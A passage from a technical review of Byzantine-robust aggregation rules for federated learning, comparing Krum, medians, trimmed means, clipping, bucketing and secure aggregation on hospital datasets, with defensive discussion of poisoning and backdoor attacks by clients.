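| 4 clients, 2 attackers | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| 6 clients, 2 attackers | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 | 20.6 |

In a separate test with four clients, one attacker planted a backdoor that made the model classify failing engines as healthy when a temperature sensor showed a particular value. The backdoor succeeded 95 per cent of the time under FedAvg, 50 per cent under the trimmed mean and the median, and 6 per cent under Krum.

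No rule can guarantee a good result when half the clients are Byzantine, so Krum's good result with two attackers among four clients does not show that it can withstand them. The two attackers worked separately, and multiplying by −10 put their updates ten times as far apart as their honest updates would have been. This probably left the two honest clients as the closest pair. If both attackers had sent the same vector, Krum would have selected it. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that the two-attacker test lies outside Krum's guarantee. Krum was also erratic against a single attacker. In four of five runs the error was near 19 cycles, but in the fifth it was about 41 because Krum had picked a poorly fitting honest client.

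With six clients, the trimmed mean did worse than the median because of rounding. Mitra and colleagues set it to remove a quarter of the values at each end. A quarter of six is 1.5, which their formula rounds down to 1, so the rule was configured for one attacker when there were two. With f̂ = 2, it would have matched the median. In a small federation, setting the trimming as a number of clients is safer than setting it as a share.

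### An audit of three hospital federations

Malkani tested eight rules on three of FLamby's datasets: FedAvg, centered clipping and the six rules that compute medians, trim values or select neighbours.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 4 hospitals | 6 regions | 6 centres |
| Training examples | 486 | 866 | 18,597 |
| Data shares in per cent | 40.9, 35.4, 17.5, 6.2 | 28.6, 18.9, 18.0, 14.9, 14.9, 4.6 | 53.4, 17.0, 14.5, 9.7, 3.5, 1.9 |
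| Model | Logistic regression | Linear survival model | Linear classifier on fixed image features |
| Score | Accuracy | C-index | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order of survival. Balanced accuracy weights each lesion type equally, however rare. All scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

Each rule had an unweighted version, and all except Krum, which does not use weights, also had a version weighted by data share. Every hospital and every pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker. The attackers trained on wrong labels, reversed their updates, sent noise or used subtler manipulations. In the runs without an attacker, the server was still configured for one or two, so these runs measure how much performance is lost when there is no attack. Malkani repeated most configurations with 20 random seeds. Of 84,344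 planned configurations, 30,130 failed the count check, and he trained the remaining 54,214.

The audit used training settings chosen by rules fixed in advance, with two documented amendments, and first reproduced FLamby's published FedAvg results to within their normal variation. However, it is a single-author preprint that tested simple models with only four or six clients. Its margins of error cover variation between random seeds but not between patients. The test sets are also small, with 254 patients in the heart set and only 32 deaths in the breast-cancer set. A difference of a point or two between rules is therefore little evidence that one is better.

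### One hospital with most of the data

The largest skin-lesion centre, centre 0, holds 53.4 per cent of the training images, which is enough to control a data-weighted median. This median sorts the values, adds up their weights from the lowest value and outputs the value at which the total reaches half. The table uses the real data shares and invented values for one parameter.

| Centre | Value | Weight | Running total |
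|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 14.5% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 9.7% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.5% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.9% | 46.6% |
| 0 | 1.4 | 53.4% | 100.0% |

The output is 1.4, centre 0's value. The other five centres together hold 46.6 per cent, so the total can never reach half without centre 0, wherever its value falls in the order. The same is true of every parameter, so the new global model is centre 0's model. This happens even without an attack, and Malkani calls it a dictatorship.

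If centre 0 sends 50 instead of 1.4, the weighted median is 50, while the unweighted median stays at 1.05. A plain data-weighted average gives 27.1, so the weighted median is worse than no defence.

The weighted geometric median has the same problem. Each client pulls on the result with a force equal to its weight, so at centre 0's update the other centres pull away with a combined force of at most 0.466, which is too little to overcome centre 0's 0.534. Centered clipping does not copy centre 0's update, but an attack by centre 0 can still shift the result. If every update is farther than τ from the reference point, centre 0 moves that point by 0.534τ in each iteration, and the other centres can move it back by at most 0.466τ.

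In Malkani's runs without an attacker, the weighted medians gave the other five centres almost no influence. Centre 1's accuracy on its own patients was 43.1, compared with 74.3 under weighted FedAvg, and centre 4's was 33.5, compared with 48.8. These centres each gained at most 0.7 points from taking part, whereas under other rules a centre gained up to 42 points.

A test that leaves out attacks by centre 0 could easily miss the danger. When two of the other five centres attacked, the weighted median lost no accuracy, because their updates did not count anyway. The table shows how much an attack by centre 0 changed balanced accuracy, excluding the effect of losing that centre's honest data.

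| Rule | Unweighted | Weighted by data share |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −8.5 | −17.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −3.8 | −25.1 |
| Geometric median | −3.3 | −19.5 |
| Centered clipping | −2.9 | −16.1 |
| Trimmed mean | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Multi-Krum | +2.0 | −1.7 |

Under most attacks the weighted median's total score fell to about 12, close to random guessing.

Weighting clients by how much data they hold can do harm even when the attackers have well under half of the total weight. The largest breast-cancer region holds 28.6 per cent of the data. When it attacked, weighting increased the damage from 3.6 to 7.9 points for the median and from 6.9 to 14.5 points for the geometric median. The two largest regions together hold 47.5 per cent. They could break a geometric median that stopped after ten Weiszfeld steps, although they could not have broken one that had converged.

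A client's share of the data also changes when another client drops out. No heart hospital holds half the data, but if Cleveland misses a round, Hungary's share rises from 35.4 to 59.9 per cent. If Hungary misses one, Cleveland's rises to 63.4 per cent.

An operator therefore needs to limit both the number of Byzantine clients and their combined weight. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) accounts for both in its theory for a related rule by using the larger of the Byzantine share of clients and the Byzantine share of examples. If only centre 0 were Byzantine, these shares would be 17 and 53.4 per cent.

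### Where to apply the weights

In Malkani's runs without an attacker, data weights raised FedAvg's score by 3.4 points on the heart data, 0.6 on breast cancer and 5.2 on skin lesions. An operator can keep part of that benefit by first trimming or selecting updates with every client counting equally, then weighting only those that remain.

In the example, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 1 removes 0.8 and centre 0's value, whether that is 1.4 or 50. The weighted average of the other four values is 0.98 in both cases. If f̂ is at least f, any Byzantine value left after trimming must lie between two honest ones, because there are too few other Byzantine clients to fill all the removed places on either side. The weighted average of the remaining values therefore stays within the honest range, though an attacker with a large weight can pull it towards the edge.

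Multi-Krum has no such guarantee for each parameter, but it also ignores weights when selecting updates. This probably explains why both it and the trimmed mean held up when centre 0 attacked. Weighting is safer with these two rules, but on breast cancer, weighting the values they kept still increased the attack damage from 4.7 to 6.9 points for the trimmed mean and from 5.2 to 7.7 for Multi-Krum.

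*Federated Learning* (2021), a survey from a signal-processing perspective, instead suggests multiplying each update by n times the client's data share before applying the rule. This seems unwise when clients hold very different amounts of data. Centre 0's update becomes 3.2 times as long and centre 5's shrinks to about a ninth of its length, so honest updates that nearly agreed end up far apart. In the example, the median of the six rescaled values is 0.68, lower than any value a centre sent.

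Malkani advises operators to keep weights out of the robust step. His skin-lesion and breast-cancer results support this advice better than his heart-disease results, where weighting inside the rule helped. When the Cleveland client attacked, the weighted median lost 8.8 points in total and the unweighted median lost 18.8. If no client comes near half of the weight, even when others drop out, testing the rule both with and without weights is worthwhile.

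### Clients that overstate their data

The audit assumes that hospitals report their example counts truthfully, which a server that never sees the data cannot easily verify. By lying about its count, a client can change how the server treats its update, as well as changing the update itself. According to the signal-processing survey, this problem is unique to federated learning. The smallest skin-lesion centre, which has 351 images, would have to claim 18,247 to hold more than half of the weight and so determine a weighted median by itself.

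Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested an attack in which clients overstate how much data they have. Twenty clients trained on small photographs. The honest clients had 2,500 images each, while the attackers had 100 each but claimed 2,500, so every update received the same weight. With eight attackers, this cut accuracy by about 20 per cent under Multi-Krum, whereas training on wrong labels or reversing updates cut it by only 2 to 5 per cent. The attack probably worked because clients with little data send short, similar updates, which Multi-Krum tends to select.

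Shi and colleagues did not test clients that claim an unusually large dataset, because they expected the server to detect them. It might do so in their experiment, where all honest clients had datasets of the same size. But the skin-lesion centres hold between 351 and 9,930 images each, so a large claim would not stand out.

*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) proposes limiting the weights before aggregation. If the server counts at most 5,778 images for any client, centre 0's share falls from 53.4 to 40 per cent, and the weighted median in the example becomes 1.0 whether centre 0 sends 1.4 or 50. The cap also limits the benefit of lying, since the smallest centre would get only 29 per cent of the weight even if it claimed a billion images. To withstand two Byzantine centres, the server would need a cap of about 2,750 images,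 which keeps any two centres below half the total weight.

### Who pays when nobody attacks

The loss in score when there is no attacker varies widely between rules, and so does the hospital most affected. The next table gives each unweighted rule's score with no attacker and f̂ = 1, followed by the client with the least influence. An influence of 1 means the client counts for an equal share of the aggregate (a quarter with four clients, a sixth with six), and 0 means it does not count.

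| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 (Switzerland, 0.49) | 79.2 (South, 0.64) | 44.3 (centre 0, 0.48) |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 (Switzerland, 0.49) | 80.5 (South, 0.80) | 46.5 (centre 0, 0.63) |
| Geometric median | 70.1 (Switzerland, 0.66) | 79.7 (West, 0.40) | 44.2 (centre 0, 0.43) |
| Centered clipping | 73.4 (Switzerland, 0.64) | 81.9 (West, 0.87) | 49.4 (centre 0, 0.83) |
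| Multi-Krum | invalid | 81.2 (West, 0.58) | 48.0 (centre 3, 0.00) |
| Krum | invalid | 69.0 (South, 0.00) | 23.2 (centre 0, 0.00) |

On the skin lesions, Krum's score is less than half of FedAvg's, and it never selects the centre with most of the images. On breast cancer, nearly three quarters of Krum's aggregate comes from Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients. Krum passes the count check in both federations, so passing that check does not mean that a rule will work well.

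The median-type rules and centered clipping discount the client whose updates lie farthest from the rest. On the heart data this is Switzerland, the smallest hospital. On the other two datasets, larger clients tend to be farther away. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* assumes instead that a large honest client will be close to the others, because more examples mean less noise. That is reasonable when all clients draw on similar data, but when their patients differ, an operator can't tell from size alone which client the rule will discount.

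An average score can hide a rule's effects on individual clients. On the skin-lesion data, the geometric median lowered the overall score from 49.6 to 44.2 but raised the smallest centre's accuracy on its own patients from 76.6 to 91.3. On the heart data, adding weights to FedAvg raised the average from 70.9 to 74.3 but lowered the worst-served hospital's score from 66.6 to 63.0. With the weighted median, the Swiss hospital had no influence and the worst score fell to 58.8.

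A subtle attack can also harm one hospital more than it harms the hospitals on average. Malkani had one heart hospital send values one standard deviation away from the honest average. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the unweighted median but only 0.3 under FedAvg. A median of four values is the average of the middle two, so an attacker who stays close to the honest values can often supply one of them.

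### Separating lost data from attack damage

Averaged over all attackers and attacks on the heart data, unweighted FedAvg scored 64.3 and the robust rules scored between 64.1 and 65.0. The defences seem to have achieved nothing, but no aggregation rule can recover the honest data that the federation loses when a hospital turns Byzantine.

Malkani separates the two effects with a leave-out control, a run without the attacking hospital. The server still uses f̂ = 1, or f̂ = 2 if a pair is missing. The remaining hospitals use the same random seed and, except in the noise attack, the same batches of patients in the same order. To make this possible, the program still draws the absent hospital's random numbers but does not train on its data. He scores all three runs on the same honest hospitals, so that

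```
attacked − clean  =  (control − clean)  +  (attacked − control)
   total change         data loss             attack damage
```

The next table shows the two parts for the largest client in each federation. Each cell gives the data loss first and the attack damage second.

| Unweighted rule | Heart: Cleveland attacks | Breast cancer: Northeast attacks | Skin lesions: centre 0 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
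| FedAvg | −8.2 / −7.2 | −3.8 / −18.8 | −10.6 / −8.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −19.1 / +0.3 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −7.5 / −3.8 |
| Geometric median | −15.0 / −1.4 | −6.2 / −6.9 | −7.7 / −3.3 |
| Centered clipping | −19.0 / −1.2 | −3.7 / −8.7 | −10.4 / −2.9 |

When Cleveland attacks, the median's score falls by 18.8 points, to about what it would be if Cleveland had not taken part, so the median blocked the attack. Without a control run that leaves Cleveland out, a tester would conclude that the median had failed.

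However, the first part, "data loss", also includes some loss caused by the rule itself. Without Cleveland, FedAvg loses only 8.2 points but the median loses 19.1, although both have the same three hospitals left. Some of the median's loss must come from keeping only one of three values per parameter. With a weighted trimmed mean, the model even scored 6.0 points higher with Cleveland attacking than with Cleveland absent. This is probably because the rule discards the attacker's extreme values and one honest value, leaving two honest values to average. With only three honest hospitals, it discards two values and keeps one. An operator should also run the leave-out control with FedAvg to see how much of the loss is due to missing data.

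The control also fails if the attack contains the missing hospital's honest information. One of Malkani's attacks, based on *A Little Is Enough*, starts from the average of all the honest updates, including the one the attacker would have sent. This can restore much of the missing data and make the attacked model look better by up to 24.9 points, so he left that attack out of the comparison. The standard formula for the same attack has another problem in small federations. With four or six clients and one attacker, the formula gives the exact average as the update to send, so there is no attack.

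Malkani recommends unweighted centered clipping as the best overall compromise, because it barely reduced performance when no client attacked and lost at most 2.9 points to attacks by the largest heart and skin-lesion clients. On breast cancer, though, it lost 8.7 points, more than twice as many as the median. A federation with similar clients might reasonably prefer the median and accept some loss of performance when no client attacks.

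### A validity checklist

1. Count the clients that are sure to report in every round, not those that have signed up. Look up the largest f̂ for that number in the first table of this section. If it is below the f̂ chosen for the threat, change the rule or recruit more clients.
2. For a trimmed mean, calculate n − 2f̂. If the answer is 1 or 2, the rule is the median, and a comparison between them is pointless.
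3. Add up the f̂ largest data shares. If the total is half or more, do not use the shares as weights in a median, geometric median or centered clipping. A limit of 40 per cent leaves some margin, because the error bound given earlier for the geometric median is more than eight times as high at 49 per cent as at 40.
4. Repeat the third step with each client missing in turn.
5. Agree on example counts before training and do not let clients change them from round to round. If nobody can verify the counts, cap them or weight all clients equally.
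6. Train without an attacker but with the chosen f̂. Record each client's influence on the aggregate and the model's accuracy on that client's own test data. If one client supplies the whole aggregate, the rule has become a dictatorship.
7. Test an attack by each client, starting with the largest, and pair every test with a leave-out control. Six clients need six controls for f = 1 and 15 for f = 2.

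## Keeping honest clients whose data differ

A robust rule can exclude an honest client even when f̂ is right and the federation is large enough, because rare data produce unusual updates. Suppose seven honest hospitals train a model whose updates have two entries. The first entry improves diagnosis of common diseases, and the second improves diagnosis of one rare disease. Five hospitals see only common diseases and send (1, 0), while two specialist hospitals see only the rare disease and send (0, 3).

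| Rule | Common diseases | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Multi-Krum, f̂ = 1, m = 6 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Mean after clipping to the median length | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.00 | 0 |
| Krum, f̂ = 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean or Multi-Krum (m = 5), f̂ = 2 | 1.00 | 0 |

The rules in the last three rows return exactly what the five general hospitals sent. More rounds don't help, because five of the seven hospitals send a zero for the rare disease in every round.

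If the two specialists were attackers, the right answer would be (1, 0). The server receives the same seven updates in both cases, and the two right answers are 0.90 apart, so any output is at least 0.45 away from one of those answers. A better filter would need information beyond the updates to solve this problem.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found the same effect with 20 honest clients that trained on handwritten digits. Each digit was rarer than the one before, and the clients held different digits. The coordinate-wise median reached 80 per cent accuracy, but the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches of training examples didn't fix this, because they reduce the noise in each client's update but not the differences caused by the clients' data.

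Attackers can exploit the same weakness without sending anything false. In the mimic attack, every Byzantine client copies the same honest client's update. The copies give that client's data too much influence, and no filter can distinguish them from the original.

### The error that training cannot remove

Allouah and colleagues state that if the honest clients' gradients have a variance of up to G², no learning algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below an amount proportional to (f/n)G².

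The reason is the one that keeps κ above f/(n − 2f). Let each client's error be (w − a)²/2, with a = 0 for n − f clients and a = z for the other f. Depending on which clients are honest, the best w is 0 or fz/(n − f), so in one of the two cases the server's answer is off by at least half the difference. With the honest variance in the second case as G², this gives

```
squared gradient  ≥  f / (4(n − 2f)) · G²
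```

For ten clients, the floor is 0.03G² when f = 1 and 0.19G² when f = 3. More rounds of training do not lower it, because even a server that knew every client's complete error curve would face the same ambiguity.

The floor disappears if G is zero, meaning that one model suits every honest client perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this typically holds for large models, which have enough parameters to fit everyone's data at once. Their convergence proof still requires the variance of honest gradients during training to be at most B² times the squared length of the average gradient, with B² below 1/(60cδ), where δ is the Byzantine share and c is a constant that depends on the rule. With δ = 0.1 and c = 1, B² must stay below 0.17. In the hospital example, the variance is 1.64 times the squared length of the average, so the proof guarantees nothing for the specialists.

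### When fewer than half is still too many

A fixed limit G² is unrealistic even for some simple models. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) give an example from least-squares regression with two honest clients and one parameter θ. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, so their variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. The paper therefore lets the variance grow with the average gradient, up to G² plus B² times the squared length of that gradient. It proves that under this assumption no algorithm can have a breakdown point above 1/(2 + B²), down from 1/2.

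The reason is that some honest clients may have no data relevant to a parameter. For example, among ten hospitals, the data of three may favour a value of 0 for some parameter and the data of three others a value of 100, while the remaining four have no patients to whom the parameter matters. The right value is 100 if the first three hospitals are Byzantine and 0 if the second three are. The other four can't break the tie, so three Byzantine clients in ten are too many. The formula gives the same limit. Among the seven honest hospitals, three have the same gradient and four have a gradient of zero, which makes B² equal to 4/3 and the breakdown point exactly 0.3.

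| B | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine clients among 10 | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 49 |
| 1 | 33% | 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 17% | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 9% | 0 | 9 |

Below the breakdown point, B also raises the floor, which becomes proportional to fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). With three Byzantine clients out of ten, raising B from 0 to 1 quadruples the floor.

These are worst cases, and a federation with B = 1 won't necessarily fail when a third of its clients become Byzantine. But passing the count check is less reassuring when clients' data differ. If only a few clients have data that can determine a parameter, those few alone must outnumber the attackers.

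### Bucketing

Bucketing makes updates more alike before the robust rule compares them. In each round, the server

1. shuffles the updates at random,
2. divides them into groups of s,
3. averages each group, and
4. applies the robust rule to the averages, with f̂ unchanged.

With s = 2, the seven hospitals form three pairs and one single. The specialists land in different groups in six rounds out of seven on average, and the coordinate-wise median of the four group averages is then (0.75, 0.75). In the remaining rounds they share a pair, and the median is (1, 0). The rare disease gets an average push of 0.64, compared with 0.86 under the plain mean and none under the median without grouping.

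Grouping also weakens the defence against attackers. It divides the variance of honest updates by s, as Karimireddy and colleagues prove, but it can also multiply the Byzantine share by s, because one bad update corrupts its whole group's average. Two attackers among the seven hospitals can corrupt two of the four groups, which is enough to break a median that would withstand three attackers without grouping. More generally, according to Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, setting s = 2 lowers the breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worst case.

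The proofs require the spoiled groups to make up less than half of all groups for the medians and less than a quarter for Krum. For 20 clients, this gives the following limits on s, where 1 means no bucketing:

| Byzantine clients to withstand | Largest s with either median | Largest s with Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | none: the share is already a quarter |

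The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Karimireddy and colleagues measured without bucketing and with bucketing at s = 2. In both tests, different clients held different digits. In the mimic test, five of the 25 clients were Byzantine.

| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | Mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 / 98.7 | 92.7 / 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 / 93.3 | 37.3 / 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 / 95.6 | 64.3 / 78.6 |
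| Geometric median | 82.6 / 97.3 | 78.9 / 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 / 98.8 | 91.5 / 92.6 |

Bucketing recovers most of the accuracy that the medians lost on the rare digits. Under the mimic attack, though, no robust rule does better than the plain mean, with or without bucketing.

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centered clipping, or the geometric median with bucketing if a suitable clipping radius is hard to find. Wang and colleagues object that centered clipping is biased when attackers send very large updates. Even if the reference point starts at the exact honest average, the attackers' clipped updates pull it away. If those updates all push in the same direction, the squared error settles at f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. No rule can guarantee a κ lower than f/(n − 2f), so this bias is hardly a reason to avoid centered clipping. The alternative from Wang and colleagues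 ignores any update farther than the radius from the reference point. This discards updates from distant attackers, but it also discards a specialist hospital's update if it falls beyond the radius, whereas clipping would keep that update at reduced strength.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replace the random groups with nearest neighbours. The server computes the distance between every pair of updates, replaces each update with the average of its n − f̂ nearest updates (including itself), and applies the robust rule to the results. The only setting is f̂. The amount of computation grows with n², as it does for Krum.

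This helps in the earlier example, where half the honest clients send −1, the other half send 1, and one Byzantine client moves the median to 1. With ten honest clients and f̂ = 1, mixing turns each −1 into 0 and each 1 into 0.2. The median becomes 0.2, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.04.

Mixing helps a small minority less. In the hospital example with f̂ = 1, each general hospital's six nearest updates must include one from a specialist, and the median after mixing is (0.83, 0.5). With f̂ = 2, each general hospital's five nearest updates all come from general hospitals, and the median is (1, 0) again. Mixing therefore gives no help to a distinct group of f̂ or fewer clients, but some to a larger group.

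The proof says that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

```
κ′ = 8f(κ + 1) / (n − f)
```

Chen and colleagues extend this to f̂ greater than f, replacing 8f with 12f̂. For the median with one Byzantine client in 100, the proven limit drops from 4.1 to 0.41. With ten in 100, it rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4. Wang and colleagues give the condition for an improvement as f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ), where the right-hand side never exceeds one ninth.

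Experiments suggest that this condition is far too strict. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 17 clients whose data differed strongly, and four of these clients were Byzantine. They ran five attacks, including the mimic attack and wrong labels, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under whichever attack did the most damage. With no Byzantine clients, the plain mean reached 98 per cent.

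| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

With nearly a quarter of the clients Byzantine, mixing raises the median's proven κ from 8.3 to 23, yet it also raised the median's worst accuracy from 19 to 75 per cent. Bucketing, by contrast, lowered the geometric median's worst accuracy. The trimmed mean and the median score the same with bucketing, presumably because 17 clients in pairs form nine groups, and removing four values from each end leaves only the median.

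The gains are large, but the scores are somewhat optimistic. Each is the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, and a server without test data can't tell when that peak occurs. Also, exactly as many clients attacked as f̂ allowed for.

### Momentum

Client momentum, described above with centered clipping, reduces the noise in each client's gradients g. One common form of the running average m is

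```
new m = β · m + (1 − β) · g
```

At β = 0.9, the value in Allouah and colleagues' experiments, momentum averages over roughly ten recent gradients. Their theorem for momentum still leaves an error proportional to κG², so momentum complements bucketing or mixing but can't replace them. Karimireddy and colleagues found in tests that when clients' data differed, momentum alone was not enough against two attacks disguised as variation between clients.

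Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* that client momentum can make matters worse, because clients' running averages drift apart when their data differ, which can break the robust rule. They also say that the theory of client momentum relies on identically distributed data. That claim is too broad, since Allouah and colleagues' theorem allows clients' data to differ.

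Xu and colleagues apply momentum on the server instead, after the robust rule. With z for the stored momentum, a for the aggregated gradient and η for the learning rate, the server computes

```
new z = β · z + a
new w = w − η · (β · new z + a)
```

Clients store nothing between rounds, so this method suits phones. Xu and colleagues report faster training and higher accuracy than other methods in most of their tests, with both similar and differing data. But the server applies momentum after the rule has combined the updates, so if the median has removed the rare disease, momentum only repeats the omission. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is no more resilient than the rule it uses.

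### When the plain mean does better

Some bad clients do less damage than a robust rule. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study clients that follow the training procedure exactly but have wrong labels. Their example is a group of users who mark spam as legitimate email. Wrong labels can push a gradient only so far. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the honest average, and ξ the largest such distance for an honest client. For a share δ of poisoned clients, the proofs limit the squared gradient that remains after long training to the following orders:

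| Rule | Remaining error | With A = ξ and δ = 0.1 | With A = ξ and δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | δ²A² | 0.01ξ² | 0.16ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² | 4ξ² |
| Centered clipping | δξ² | 0.1ξ² | 0.4ξ² |
| Lowest possible | δ² · min(A², ξ²) | 0.01ξ² | 0.16ξ² |

The plain mean reaches the lowest possible order if A is no larger than the order of ξ. Peng and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple classifier when each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. However, the table compares upper limits and leaves out constant factors, so it can't show that a trimmed mean actually does worse. The argument therefore depends on the experiments.

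Those experiments used ten clients, one of which poisoned its data by changing every label, for instance from b to 9 − b. When each client held one class, the plain mean was the most accurate rule on handwritten digits and on small photographs, and the trimmed mean failed on both neural networks. This was probably because only one client held each class, so the trimmed mean removed that client's values for the class as outliers. The plain mean was still less accurate than it was without an attack, partly because the only client with examples of one class had mislabeled them.

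The plain mean's advantage depends on how much the clients' data differ. When every client had a similar mix of digits, the plain mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for the simple classifier, and about as accurate as most of them for neural networks. In separate experiments on digits, Peng and colleagues varied the mix of classes and the share of wrong labels. At the most uneven mix, the plain mean was the best rule whether the poisoned client changed all of its labels or none. At a slightly less uneven mix, it was best with up to 80 per cent wrong labels.

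The result does not apply to clients that can send arbitrary updates, because A then has no limit. The proof also assumes that clients have equal weights and send one momentum vector per step, rather than training locally for many steps as in FedAvg. An operator who expects mislabelled data but can't rule out broken software could limit A by clipping updates to a large radius before averaging.

### What to do about a rare client

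A robust rule harms a group of people mainly when that group is concentrated in a few clients. If 5 per cent of every hospital's patients have a rare disease, every update contains some information about it, but if two specialist hospitals treat everyone who has the disease, the rule may remove that information entirely. Tests therefore have to measure accuracy for each class and patient group as well as for each hospital.

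Before training, the operator can ask how many clients hold data from each class or patient group. If f̂ or fewer do, a rule that withstands f̂ Byzantine clients may ignore that class or group. The operator can respond in three ways.

The operator can **loosen the filter**. In the hospital example, lowering f̂ from 2 to 1 raises the trimmed mean's value for the rare disease from 0 to 0.60, but two attackers could then break the rule. Clipping updates to the median length gives a value of 0.29 and limits each attacker's influence to a seventh of that length. When the clients are institutions, the operator can also inspect the specialists' data handling and software in person and exempt them from the filter. The inspection provides information that the updates lack, but the filter won't stop an exempt hospital's updates if it later fails.

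To **personalise the model**, each client trains the finished shared model further on its own data and keeps the result. The specialists get a model that recognises the rare disease without sending anything through the filter. But they need enough data of their own to train it, and the five general hospitals still have a model that will miss their first patient with the disease.

**Accepting the exclusion** can be reasonable if an attack is likely and the missing classes matter little. The operator should tell the excluded clients and record which classes the model has not learned, so that nobody uses it to diagnose those classes.

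## Filtering when the server cannot see individual updates

Most of the rules described so far require the server to read each client's update, and many federations do not allow that. A server can sometimes reconstruct training data from an update, which defeats the purpose of keeping the data with the clients. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but this also hides Byzantine updates.

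### Masks that cancel in the sum

*Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) and *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) describe the usual protocol in much the same way:

1. Every two clients agree on a secret seed and derive the same random mask from it. One of them adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
2. Each client also adds a private mask.
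3. Each client splits its seeds into shares and distributes them among the others, so that a set minimum number of clients can reconstruct a seed together.
4. The server adds up the masked updates, and the pairwise masks cancel.
5. The server asks the remaining clients for the shares it needs to remove the private masks, and any pairwise masks left over from clients that dropped out.

Suppose three clients hold updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 50. The first and second share a mask of 37, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share 5. In each pair, the first-named client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The server, which doesn't know the masks, receives 49.8, −31 and 33. These add up to 51.8, as the original values do, but the extreme update no longer stands out.

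Masking takes fairly little time. *OLYMPIA* (2023) simulated 64 clients with 10,000 parameters each, and the most common protocol took 2.9 seconds, or 3.8 seconds with protection against participants that break its rules. The privacy masking gives depends on how many clients are in the sum. In a federation of three hospitals, two that work with the server can subtract their own updates from the sum to obtain the third's.

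The median and the trimmed mean need the order of the values for each parameter, and Krum needs the distance between every two updates, but the server can't recover either from a sum. In the seven-client example, the sum is 56.4, which the server would also receive if every client had sent about 8.06. The server can still discard a round if the sum has an abnormally large norm, but then a single attacker can stop the training by sending an oversized update in every round.

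### Clipping by the clients

The simplest remedy is to move the filter to the clients. TensorFlow's *tff.learning.secure_aggregator* combines adaptive zeroing and clipping with a secure sum. Because the server can't see the updates, each client has to clip its own. This is enough for a client with bad data and working software, but a hostile client can skip the clipping. In the seven-client example with a radius of 1.4, skipping it raises the mean from 1.11 to 8.06, and the server can't tell which client skipped it.

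To prevent this, the server can require a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. Such proofs can be large. For 262,000 parameters, *RoFL* (2021) measured an upload per client of 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, with a limit on the update's length, and 51 MB with a limit on its largest entry.

The second kind of proof takes much less work if the server checks only a random sample of entries. *RoFL* assumes that an attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of the entries, in which case checking about 3,700 of them misses only one attack in 100 million. But a client that puts one enormous entry among the 262,000 would escape this check 98.6 per cent of the time.

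Proofs also have less overhead if each client splits its update into random-looking shares for two or more servers. *PINE* (2023) presents a length check for this arrangement whose overhead is small at 10,000 parameters and negligible for large models. The updates stay private unless the servers pool their shares. None of these proofs stops a backdoor whose update is within the length limit.

### The geometric median from repeated sums

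A server can compute the geometric median from sums because each step of the Weiszfeld iteration is a weighted average. In RFA, Pillutla and colleagues' method, the server sends clients its current estimate of the median, z. Each client computes a weight inversely proportional to its update's distance from z, then submits the weight and the weighted update to a secure sum. The server divides the total of the weighted updates by the total of the weights to get the next z.

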